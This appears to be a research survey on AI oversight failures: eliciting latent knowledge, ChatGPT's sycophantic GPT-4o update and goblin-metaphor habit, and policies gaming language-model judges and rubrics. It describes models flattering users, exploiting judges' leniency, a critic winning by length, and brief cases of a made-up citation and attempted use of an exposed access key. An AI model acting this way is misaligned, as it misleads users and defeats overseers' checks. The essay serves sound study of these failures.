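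Two kinds of reporter could result. A direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and puts that into words. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Both answer correctly as long as people judge the video correctly. When a plan fools the camera, the translator reports the theft, but the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. The simulator is useless as a check on the original score because both depend on what people believe when they see the video.

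Mistakes in the training labels favour the simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and mislabel 50 because the picture is misleading. The simulator's answers match all 10,000 labels, but the translator's differ from those 50, so training that rewards agreement with the labels will select the simulator.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two theorems about this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The first shows that if an evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every system that earns the highest possible reward in all circumstances will copy the evaluator's judgement instead of reporting its own. The second shows that training may still produce such a system when the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation. This second theorem covers training methods that don't distinguish between systems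 that perform equally well. It shows that copying is possible but doesn't give its probability, and a method that also examined how a system reaches its answers could avoid it.

### Remedies for the vault and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras, ideally watching one another, is a sensible remedy, but they don't want to rely on it because a capable enough system might find plans that fool all the cameras together. They count a training method as a failure if they can describe even one plausible case where it would produce a dishonest reporter. Their counterexamples therefore show how a remedy could fail, not that it usually would.

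One way to improve the labels is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results, knowing what really happened. This would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates an ideally careful viewer who checks for every trick a human could devise. Such a reporter would still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

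AI assistants could teach the labellers more, but the predictor may learn some things from data far more easily than people can learn them through science, even with help. The labellers might instead adopt the predictor's model of the world. In the worst case, that model contains nothing they would recognise as a diamond, and they would not know how to use it to answer the question.

Other remedies leave the labels alone and penalise features that the human simulator is likely to have.

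| What training penalises | Why this might favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | If the predictor is large enough, translating its model is more complex still |
| Computing time | The translator can reuse the predictor's work | Simulating a person may still be quicker than translating a very large model |
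| Use of results from late in the predictor's calculation | The simulator needs the finished video | The predictor may establish that nobody will notice a theft before it establishes whether the theft happens |
| Working with many different predictors | The simulator needs only the video, which any predictor supplies | A simulator can check for the expected predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
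| Inconsistent answers across similar cases | The simulator's answer changes when tampering becomes just visible | A reporter might find false answers that pass every consistency check people can apply |

Christiano and colleagues consider some of these counterexamples weak. They describe their argument against consistency checks as far from conclusive, and they leave open whether well-chosen training cases could make the penalty on computing time work.

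The Alignment Research Center then invited the public to propose better solutions, and its *ELK prize results* covers 197 proposals, 32 of which won $5,000 to $20,000. One winning idea was to penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the world changes only slightly. In an imagined series of robberies, the thief puts a false picture in front of the camera a little faster each time. Once the movement fits between two frames, the simulator's answer suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe", while the translator's stays "stolen". But the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where inserting the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning, so honest answers would jump too.

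Another group of winners proposed rewarding reporters whose answers help a second AI system with some task, on the theory that true answers carry more useful information. A reporter could instead pass information in code, through its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The organisers noted that this counterexample also makes the pessimistic assumption that such a code would be easy enough to compute.

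Christiano and colleagues suggest that a developer who had to act without a solution could train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as a problem if any one of them reports tampering. A human simulator would produce a false "all is well", so a single alarm that no human would have raised deserves more weight than a reassuring majority. This rule stops working if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with each other. It also fails if every reporter is a human simulator, and their agreement would not reveal the error they share.

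Later experiments give some reason to think that a translator can exist in practice. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models that researchers trained to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity, especially in the middle layers, could usually recover the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one. The researchers had planted the errors and could check the results against known answers, but the vault's owners would have no such answers for the plans that worry them most.

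## Two ChatGPT incidents: the flattering GPT-4o update and the goblin metaphors

The human simulator in the vault tells people what they would believe anyway, because its training rewarded agreement with their judgements. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, developed a similar fault in April 2025. After an update, its default model, GPT-4o, flattered users, praised their poor ideas and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) define in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* as a tendency to affirm a user's view even when it conflicts with the facts or sound judgement.

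### How the update came to flatter people

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24 and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives in every conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

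OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, such as fresher data and better use of memory, together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

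A model from Shapira and colleagues shows how that can happen. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard training pushes, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose a share p of the old model's answers are flattering, and each of these earns d points more than a frank answer would. The new share is then

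p′ = p·e^(βd) / (p·e^(βd) + 1 − p).

Flattery grows if d is positive and shrinks if it is negative. Let p be 20% and β be 2, and let the primary reward give flattering answers one point less than frank ones (d = −1). Training then cuts flattery to 3%. Suppose two changes each raise d by 0.6. With either change alone, d is −0.4 and flattery still falls, to 10%, but with both, d is +0.2 and flattery rises to 27%. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights. In real training, rewards also vary from answer to answer, and a few flattering answers with very high rewards can make flattery more common even if flattering answers score lower on average.

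### What the checks measured

| Check before launch | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Good enough for the A/B test to go ahead |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the new model |
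| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers said it felt slightly off |

OpenAI says it missed the problem because its offline evaluations were too narrow and its A/B test lacked the right signals. The term "common-mode failure" is an interpretation of this account, not OpenAI's own wording, and it fits only the A/B test.

That test and the new reward both used thumbs ratings, so both assumed that an answer users approve of is a good answer. If users tend to give flattery a thumbs-up, training on the reward makes the model more flattering, and the test then records the flattery as an improvement. Side-by-side preferences and usage also depend on users' approval. Running the test on more people would not have removed this bias.

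OpenAI also used the A/B test to help choose the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in The New York Times. They report that engineers built many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers of one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back daily. Training had already favoured flattery, and picking the winner on those measures favoured it again.

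The thumbs ratings and the A/B test shared another weakness, because in both the person who asked the question also graded the answer. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) quotes OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who thinks this arrangement probably causes sycophancy. People who ask about their own business plan usually hope to hear that it is good. After the launch, one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". That user already knew the right answer, so the flattery was obvious.

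OpenAI has not broken down the A/B results, so flattery may not have been the main reason people preferred the update. Lambert suggests the new model may have been a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only in personal reflection and debate. If so, users' approval was partly deserved, but the test could not separate the deserved part from the rest.

The offline evaluations missed the flattery for a simpler reason. OpenAI's required pre-launch tests did not measure it, although the company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, said they should not be sycophantic. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) links to two public datasets for measuring it. Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, also concludes in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company "hadn't run the right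 tests", and he asks what those tests would have shown.

The expert testers did notice something off, but OpenAI overruled them because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". The decision is easier to understand given that, according to Lambert, OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release and models often feel slightly strange. But most of those signals contained no information about flattery, so almost the only evidence against the testers' concern was an A/B test with the same bias as the reward.

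Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI overruled a specific warning about sycophancy.

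### What OpenAI promised and what followed

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and offer some users an optional early test phase. These changes address the missing sycophancy test and the overruled warning from testers.

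The A/B test is harder to fix, and OpenAI said only that it would improve the test. An earlier, shorter OpenAI account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which is still approval, measured over a longer period. A study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gives some reason to doubt that measure, because the people who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. The study doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, but it does show that people who keep coming back aren't necessarily doing well.

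OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reported a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the new default model, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paid users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. The card does not state whether the same grader produced the training scores and the published results. If it did, both would share the grader's errors. In controlled experiments with language-model judges, scores have improved while true quality fell.

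Some outside evidence is consistent with OpenAI's figures. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a team from Common Sense Media and Stanford University found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health issues, though it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. The team did not rely on OpenAI's score, but it tested something related to flattery, not flattery itself.

### Goblins

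OpenAI took much longer to trace ChatGPT's habit of using goblin metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

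The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and users noticed too. One discussion thread was titled *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* This time OpenAI compared the personality settings that users can choose for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

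The instructions for this personality asked for playful language, which could account for some of the difference. To find out whether training had also contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers with and without creature words that the model had given to the same task during training. One reward, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets.

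That did not explain the goblins in ordinary conversations, because OpenAI had applied the reward only with the Nerdy instructions. But when OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training, they had risen by nearly the same proportion without the instructions as with them. OpenAI also reuses its models' answers as examples for further training. Some of the rewarded answers contained goblins, so a model could learn to mention them by imitation even if the reward no longer applied.

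OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and its training examples included many goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed the model in Codex to avoid mentioning such creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

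### Why counting words worked

The Nerdy reward scored one answer at a time, and OpenAI says a single "little goblin" in an answer is harmless or even charming. The problem was how often the word appeared across many answers, which a score for a single answer cannot measure. Even a slight bonus for the word can make it more common, yet a human grader reading the same answers one by one might well have approved of them all.

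A word count records only how often a word appears, not the quality of the answers. Suppose "goblin" appeared once per 10,000 answers before GPT-5.1 and 2.75 times per 10,000 afterwards, a rise of 175%. (OpenAI does not give the actual rate.) A tester who reads 1,000 answers from the new model has only about a 24% chance of seeing the word. In a million answers, the count rises from 100 to 275, while chance variation around 100 is about 10, so the change is far too large to be noise.

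Someone had to think of the word before it could be counted, and in this case a researcher happened to have come across it. A count also doesn't show whether a word is out of place, and most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. Finally, a count needs a baseline from before the overuse began, so comparing GPT-5.5 only with GPT-5.4 would have made the problem look smaller than it was.

OpenAI mentions no check that shared the Nerdy reward's preference for creatures. By its account, the usual evaluations did not reveal the habit, much as they had not revealed the flattery. The most likely way for a checker to pick up the same preference was through the reuse of rewarded answers in training. OpenAI warns that a habit can spread if such answers go into preference data, and a reward model trained on that data could learn to favour goblins. OpenAI does not report that this happened.

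### How long each fault lasted

The GPT-4o episode lasted about three and a half days, according to Lambert. Users could recognise the flattery in a single reply, and they complained right away. In the goblin case, about four months passed between the first word count and the end of the Nerdy personality, and the next model still used goblin metaphors.

The short duration given for GPT-4o covers only the HH version. OpenAI replaced it with an earlier version from late March, called GG, which was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had received puzzling emails in March from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and he wrote that "the last couple of" updates were sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding, and publicly described it as having "more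 balanced responses". An A/B test between a new version and the current one can reveal at most a difference in flattery, so it can't detect flattery that both versions share.

### How far OpenAI's accounts can be trusted

OpenAI wrote both accounts about its own product after the public had noticed the problem. Its admissions are fairly credible, since it had little reason to invent a missing test or an ignored warning, but its explanations of the causes need more support. In May 2025 it called its account of the GPT-4o update an "early assessment" and said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI has not published the most direct test, which would be to retrain the update without the thumbs reward and compare the results. Shapira and colleagues say such company reports fit the idea that preference training amplifies sycophancy, but they consider the earlier evidence mostly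 observational. In their own experiments, learned rewards often favoured agreement, and this changed behaviour in every configuration they tried. These results make OpenAI's explanation plausible but don't confirm it for this update.

The evidence on goblins is better because OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks and tracked goblin mentions with and without the Nerdy instructions. However, OpenAI does not report the number of datasets or how much extra reward answers earned for mentioning goblins. Mentions dropped in GPT-5.4 after the Nerdy personality was removed, but its instructions were removed too, so the drop does not measure how much the reward had contributed.

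Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. In the July 2025 Georgetown Law brief, four former US government technology officials noted that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged independent verification. They asked who approved the April release, what scores the update had to reach and which internal reports had described sycophancy. The newspaper interviews, some with employees who spoke anonymously, provided a little of this information.

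We also can't tell from the two accounts how common such faults are, because both cover faults that people had already spotted. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, OpenAI explained the goblins only after people had found the instruction about creatures in Codex. In September 2026 the company disclosed six more incidents of misbehaviour by its models and introduced a framework for publishing such reports sooner, whether or not it has fully explained or fixed the behaviour. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) lists among them a model that made up a citation and one that tried to use an exposed access key. Faster reports would give outsiders more cases to examine, though OpenAI still decides what goes into them.

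Researchers outside OpenAI can at least test parts of the explanation on their own models. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) gave a small open model the first line of the Nerdy instructions, told it to mention goblins in every answer, and kept the answers that did as training data. Researchers can use such data to study how a habit spreads from one context to another. But the habit in these experiments comes from example answers, so they can't settle whether a reward started it at OpenAI.

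## Training and grading with the same language-model judge

OpenAI could find the goblins by counting how often a word appeared, but developers can't tell by counting whether an explanation is sound or advice is good. They often use a language-model judge to supply the reward for such tasks, and may then use the same judge to measure how much the policy has improved.

The judge is usually frozen, which means that training changes the policy but not the judge. That can make it look like a fixed yardstick, but its pass rate mixes two things. Let a be the share of the policy's answers that are right, t the share of right answers the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers it accepts. Then

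pass rate = a·t + (1 − a)·f.

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the policy is right half the time. The pass rate is then 60%. If the pass rate rises to 75%, the policy may now be right 75% of the time, or it may still be right half the time but give wrong answers that the judge accepts 60% of the time. The pass rate alone can't distinguish these cases. Zhou (2026) points out in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that the pass rate can exceed the policy's accuracy, a, by at most 1 − a, so the less accurate the policy is, the more the pass rate can rise without a gain in accuracy.

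### What a second judge reports

Some researchers who trained and graded with one judge have repeated the grading with another. In *Autorubric* (2026), the gain was 0.039 when graded by the Gemini model used as the training judge and 0.023 when graded by a GPT model. The GPT model graded a new set of generated answers, so chance may explain part of the difference. In *How2Everything* (2026), a study of how-to instructions, one small model gained 13.2 points under the training judge and about 9.2 under both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another model gained slightly more under GPT-5 than under the training judge.

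*Judging the Judges* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison because both judges graded the same saved answers to medical questions with the same rubric. GPT-4o-mini was the usual grader and had also been used to train one of the policies.

| Judge used in training | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | 33.5 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 |

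GPT-4o-mini rated the three policies almost equally. GLM-5.3-Flash, the outside judge, rated the two policies trained with GPT judges clearly lower than the third, which fits the tendency of judges to favour models similar to themselves. But GLM-5.3-Flash's ratings aren't ground truth either, so the table can't show which judge was right.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used Qwen2.5-72B both to supply the training reward and to grade the results, then compared its judgments with those of human annotators on 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The judge had accepted none of the answers that the annotators considered wrong. The task was simple fact-checking, which may be why using the same judge for both did no visible harm. The sample was also small enough to miss a low error rate. If 50 of the later answers were wrong, a judge that accepts 5% of wrong answers would still have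 about an 8% chance of accepting none of them.

### Arithmetic problems with known answers

Wang ran the loop on school arithmetic problems, where a program can compare each answer with the correct number. The policies were two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. After initial training on worked solutions, the smaller model solved 33% of 200 held-out problems and the larger solved 61%.

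Wang then trained them against frozen judges from several model families. At each step, the policy wrote eight answers to each of eight problems, and training raised the probability of answers that scored above their problem's average. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and had to reply "Yes" or "No" when asked if the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes". For each of twelve pairings of judge and policy, Wang set a cut-off at which the judge accepted 80% of right answers before training.

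The table gives the results for the smaller policy. Its last column, the fooled fraction (f_late − f_start) / (1 − f_start), measures how far the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers moved from its starting value towards 100%.

| Judge | Acceptance, start → step 150 | Accuracy at step 150 (start: 0.33) | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
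| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3B | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.85 |

Under the 3B Qwen judge, the share of answers accepted rose from 0.57 to 0.91 while accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. Even if the judge accepted every correct answer at the end, at least 0.91 − 0.25 = 0.66 of all answers were wrong but accepted, or at least 72% of those it accepted. A developer with no other check would have reported a 34-point gain for a policy whose accuracy had fallen by 8 points.

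None of the twelve pairings raised average accuracy by more than 0.04, which is about the size of chance variation on 200 problems. To test whether the judge rewards were the cause, Wang repeated the training with correct labels as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy then rose by 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), so the judge reward explains why it had not improved before. The smaller policy showed no detectable gain even with correct labels, so its failure to improve may have had another cause. But its accuracy was still 0.32 at the end of that control, which suggests that the judge rewards caused its falls to 0.25 and below.

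In one case, the 7B Qwen judge accepted a wrong answer to a problem about how many pictures three children draw in total. Randy draws 5, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. Each step of the larger policy's answer reads like a normal solution. It correctly finds 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then adds 5 + 8 + 28 and gets 31 instead of 41.

Most of the accepted wrong answers were of this ordinary kind. A language-model agent classified the first mistake in 220 of them and found a wrong calculation plan in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. In most pairings, the accepted wrong answers were also shorter than the ones the judge rejected. A filter for strange phrases or padding would therefore have missed most of them.

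Even a developer who had the correct answers could have misread the results, because accuracy on the training problems rose at first in eleven of the twelve pairings. The policy picks its words partly at random during training, and it learned to produce its most likely answer more consistently. For the larger policy under the 3B judge, accuracy on random samples had risen by 0.23 by step 50. When the policy always used its most likely next word, accuracy rose by only 0.035, which is within chance variation.

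### Judges from other families

Among the judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the Qwen judge was fooled less often than the judges from other families, even though both policies were also Qwen models and might have been expected to share its blind spots. The smaller policy's fooled fraction was 0.37 with the Qwen judge, 0.67 with Llama and 0.85 with OLMo-2.

A judge's initial ability to tell right answers from wrong ones predicted the fooled fraction better than its model family did. Wang measured this ability as the chance that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. It was 0.89 for the 7B Qwen judge, 0.84 for the 8B Llama and 0.83 for the 7B OLMo-2. Across the twelve pairings, its rank correlation with the fooled fraction was −0.69 (interval −0.94 to −0.14). A developer who replaces a strong judge with a weaker one from another company may therefore make the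 reward easier to exploit.

That result is about which judge to train against, whereas a second judge used only to check the results has to catch what the first one missed. Wang also gave the 3B Llama judge wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. It accepted those that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge about as often as other wrong answers, or less often. It accepted those that had fooled the two stronger Qwen judges somewhat more often, at rates between 0.07 and 0.36. So a judge from another family still caught many of the errors, but it was less useful against those that had fooled a stronger judge.

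In Zhou's experiment, more of the errors carried over to other judges. A Qwen3 model was trained on its own verdicts about its answers to the same kind of problem, under instructions that suppressed its reasoning and kept accuracy low. The share of its answers that it passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. In one run, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge. Requiring the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all to accept an answer still let through 55% of the wrong ones.

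Shared error accounts for only part of that 55%. The Qwen judge accepted 91% of the wrong answers, and the other two judges accepted 57% and 92%. If the three had erred independently, they would all have accepted the same wrong answer about 48% of the time (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92). Most of the panel's failure therefore came from each judge being too lenient by then. Training had made all three more lenient, though it used only the Qwen judge's verdicts.

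Zhou found a remedy that kept the same judge. When the judge had to write down its own answer before deciding, with the policy's solution still in view, it accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers. When it was told to recompute the answer before deciding, it still accepted 72%. The remedy needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that is easy to compare. In a programming test, it made the smallest judge's selections slightly worse, because that judge's own solutions were mostly wrong.

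### How far the arithmetic result extends

Wang used one task and one judge prompt, with two to four training runs for each pairing of judge and policy. The policies had at most 1.5 billion parameters. The judges had at most 8 billion and answered without reasoning first. Twelve pairings were too few to separate the effect of the judge's ability from the effect of the gap in ability between judge and policy.

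The program that supplied the ground truth made mistakes too. It sometimes took the last number in a solution as the answer, so it read "240 oysters in 2 hours" as 2. Of 300 sampled answers that it marked wrong and the judge accepted, 17 were right. Correcting for these errors lowers the fooled fraction for the larger policy and the 7B Qwen judge from 0.41 to 0.37 and barely changes the others.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found a related pattern with much larger models. They trained a policy similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as the frozen judge. Training on the judge's reward first raised accuracy from a little under 0.67 to a peak of 0.726, but accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. Training on correct answers raised accuracy to 0.773. Without those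 answers, a developer could not have seen the peak, and so would not have known when to stop training.

They also trained the policy to act as a critic, which argued against each solution before the judge decided. Accuracy then peaked at 0.747, closing 45% of the gap to training on correct answers, and stayed near that level for much longer. The researchers had to limit the length of the critic's arguments because in early trials it learned to win by writing more.

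### When the reference judge's scores rise too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a case in which a reference judge's scores rose when a policy learned to exploit the training judge (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*).

The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It scored about 164,000 example answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to judge from those scores. The Qwen3 judges then supplied the reward for training three policies on general user requests. Finally, gpt-oss-120b graded the policies on 1,000 new requests, although its scores had already influenced their training indirectly, through the Qwen3 judges.

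Some of the Qwen3 judges gave only a score, while others first wrote out their reasoning. Policies trained with the score-only judges eventually got close to the maximum reward, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. With the reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising along with the reward.

When the researchers read 100 outputs from one of the policies, they found that it was exploiting the reasoning judges instead of giving better answers, although the scores had suggested that these judges solved the problem. Changing the instructions to gpt-oss-120b did not fix this. The same policy also beat the baseline model in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers. This was a higher rate than Gemini 2.5's. The other two policies did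 not do as well on the benchmark.

The reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues left the reasoning out of the judges' training, policies scored well only with the judges that had trained them. This suggests that the reasoning passed on some of gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses. Judges trained on the reasoning may instead have been harder to fool, so the policies kept only methods that also work on other strong judges. The success with GPT-4.1 fits the second explanation, though GPT-4.1 is also an OpenAI model and may share weaknesses with gpt-oss-120b.

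The judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers gave little warning. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the small reasoning judge scored 85.9 when its training included the written reasoning and 85.1 when it did not. The largest score-only judge reached 87.8.

### Overall agreement and picking the best answer

Agreement figures can also mislead because they combine easy comparisons with the ones a developer needs. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts and compared the scores with reference labels. Across all the answers, the correlation was 0.47, which many developers would find acceptable. But choosing the answer with the highest score achieved only 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice:

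recovery = (quality of judge's choice − quality of random choice) / (quality of best answer − quality of random choice).

The overall correlation was higher because some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones. A judge that recognises this will agree with the labels across prompts, but that doesn't help it choose between answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. If r_b is the correlation between prompt averages and r_w the correlation within prompts, the overall correlation is

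r = r_b·√(0.74 × 0.81) + r_w·√(0.26 × 0.19).

Landesberg measured r_w as 0.27, so the second term contributes only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. With the same variances, a judge that could not rank answers to the same prompt at all would still have an overall correlation of about 0.41.

Ties made the choice harder. The judge used only about twenty different scores and gave two answers the same score 67% of the time. Suppose four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the judge scores them all the same. The developer has to pick one at random, for an average quality of 0.74, even if the judge was right that all four were good.

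Asking the judge to compare two answers directly raised recovery from 21% to 61% in a test with pairs, but in stricter tests with four answers, direct comparison did worse than scoring each answer separately. Adding deliberately bad answers to the test raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge had become no better at choosing between good ones.

Landesberg studied selection with a fixed judge and did not train a policy. But training methods like Wang's also compare answers to the same prompt, and they subtract the group's average, which removes whatever the judge got right about the prompt as a whole. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested judges in training and found that more accurate verdicts did not always produce better policies. Replacing true-or-false verdicts with scores from 0 to 10 reduced ties and gave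 better policies in ten of sixteen comparisons. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the change gave better policies in seven of eight comparisons, even though that judge's finer scores were less accurate.

Their evidence is also weakened by the choice of final grader, gpt-oss-120b, which is a larger model from the same family as the judge that showed the clearest benefit. Finer scores may have taught the policies more about good answers, or more about what that family of judges rates highly.

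## Changing the judge but keeping the rubric

A judge from another company may still grade with the same rubric as the training judge. In May 2026, researchers at Scale AI tested what such a judge catches and misses. Their study, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separates judge error from rubric error. A judge error is a wrong verdict on a criterion, such as giving credit for a warning that the answer doesn't contain. A rubric error remains even if every verdict is right, because an answer can meet the criteria and still be bad.

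### From a rubric to a reward

Every question in the study has its own rubric. The judge decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met as a share of the total weight:

reward = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w_d·g_d) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_d).

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer marked as meeting only the first and third criteria scores 0.7.

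The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection of automatically generated rubrics. *Rubric Dropout*, a later study that used the same collection, reprints the rubric for a question about the typical age of children with nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. The answer, about 1 to 4 years, fits on one line. The rubric's sixteen criteria require, among other things, a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, a section titled "Upper Age Limit" and the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Two criteria require a brief, focused answer, but a long answer that meets the other fourteen loses only the weight of those two.

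The Scale AI researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and separately on about 19,800 science questions. They trained it twice in each field, once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and once with gpt-oss-120b as a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the results but never supplied the reward. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

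The panel first graded with the training rubric, so that only the judge differed from training. The same three models then compared answers without the rubric.

### The exploitation rate

As training goes on, the judge gives the policy credit for criteria it did not meet before. Some of this credit reflects better answers and some reflects the judge's mistakes. The exploitation rate is used to separate the two. Among criteria newly credited between checkpoints 25 training steps apart, it is the share, by weight, that all three panel judges reject.

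Suppose the training judge credits four criteria at the current checkpoint:

| Criterion | Weight | Credited at the previous checkpoint? | Panel judges who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | No | 3 |
| B | 3 | No | 0 |
| C | 2 | No | 1 |
| D | 4 | Yes | 0 |

A, B and C are new, with a total weight of 10. D doesn't count because its credit is old. B is the only one that every panel judge rejects, so the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. C counts as correct because one panel judge accepts it, but a majority vote would reject it and raise the rate to 50%.

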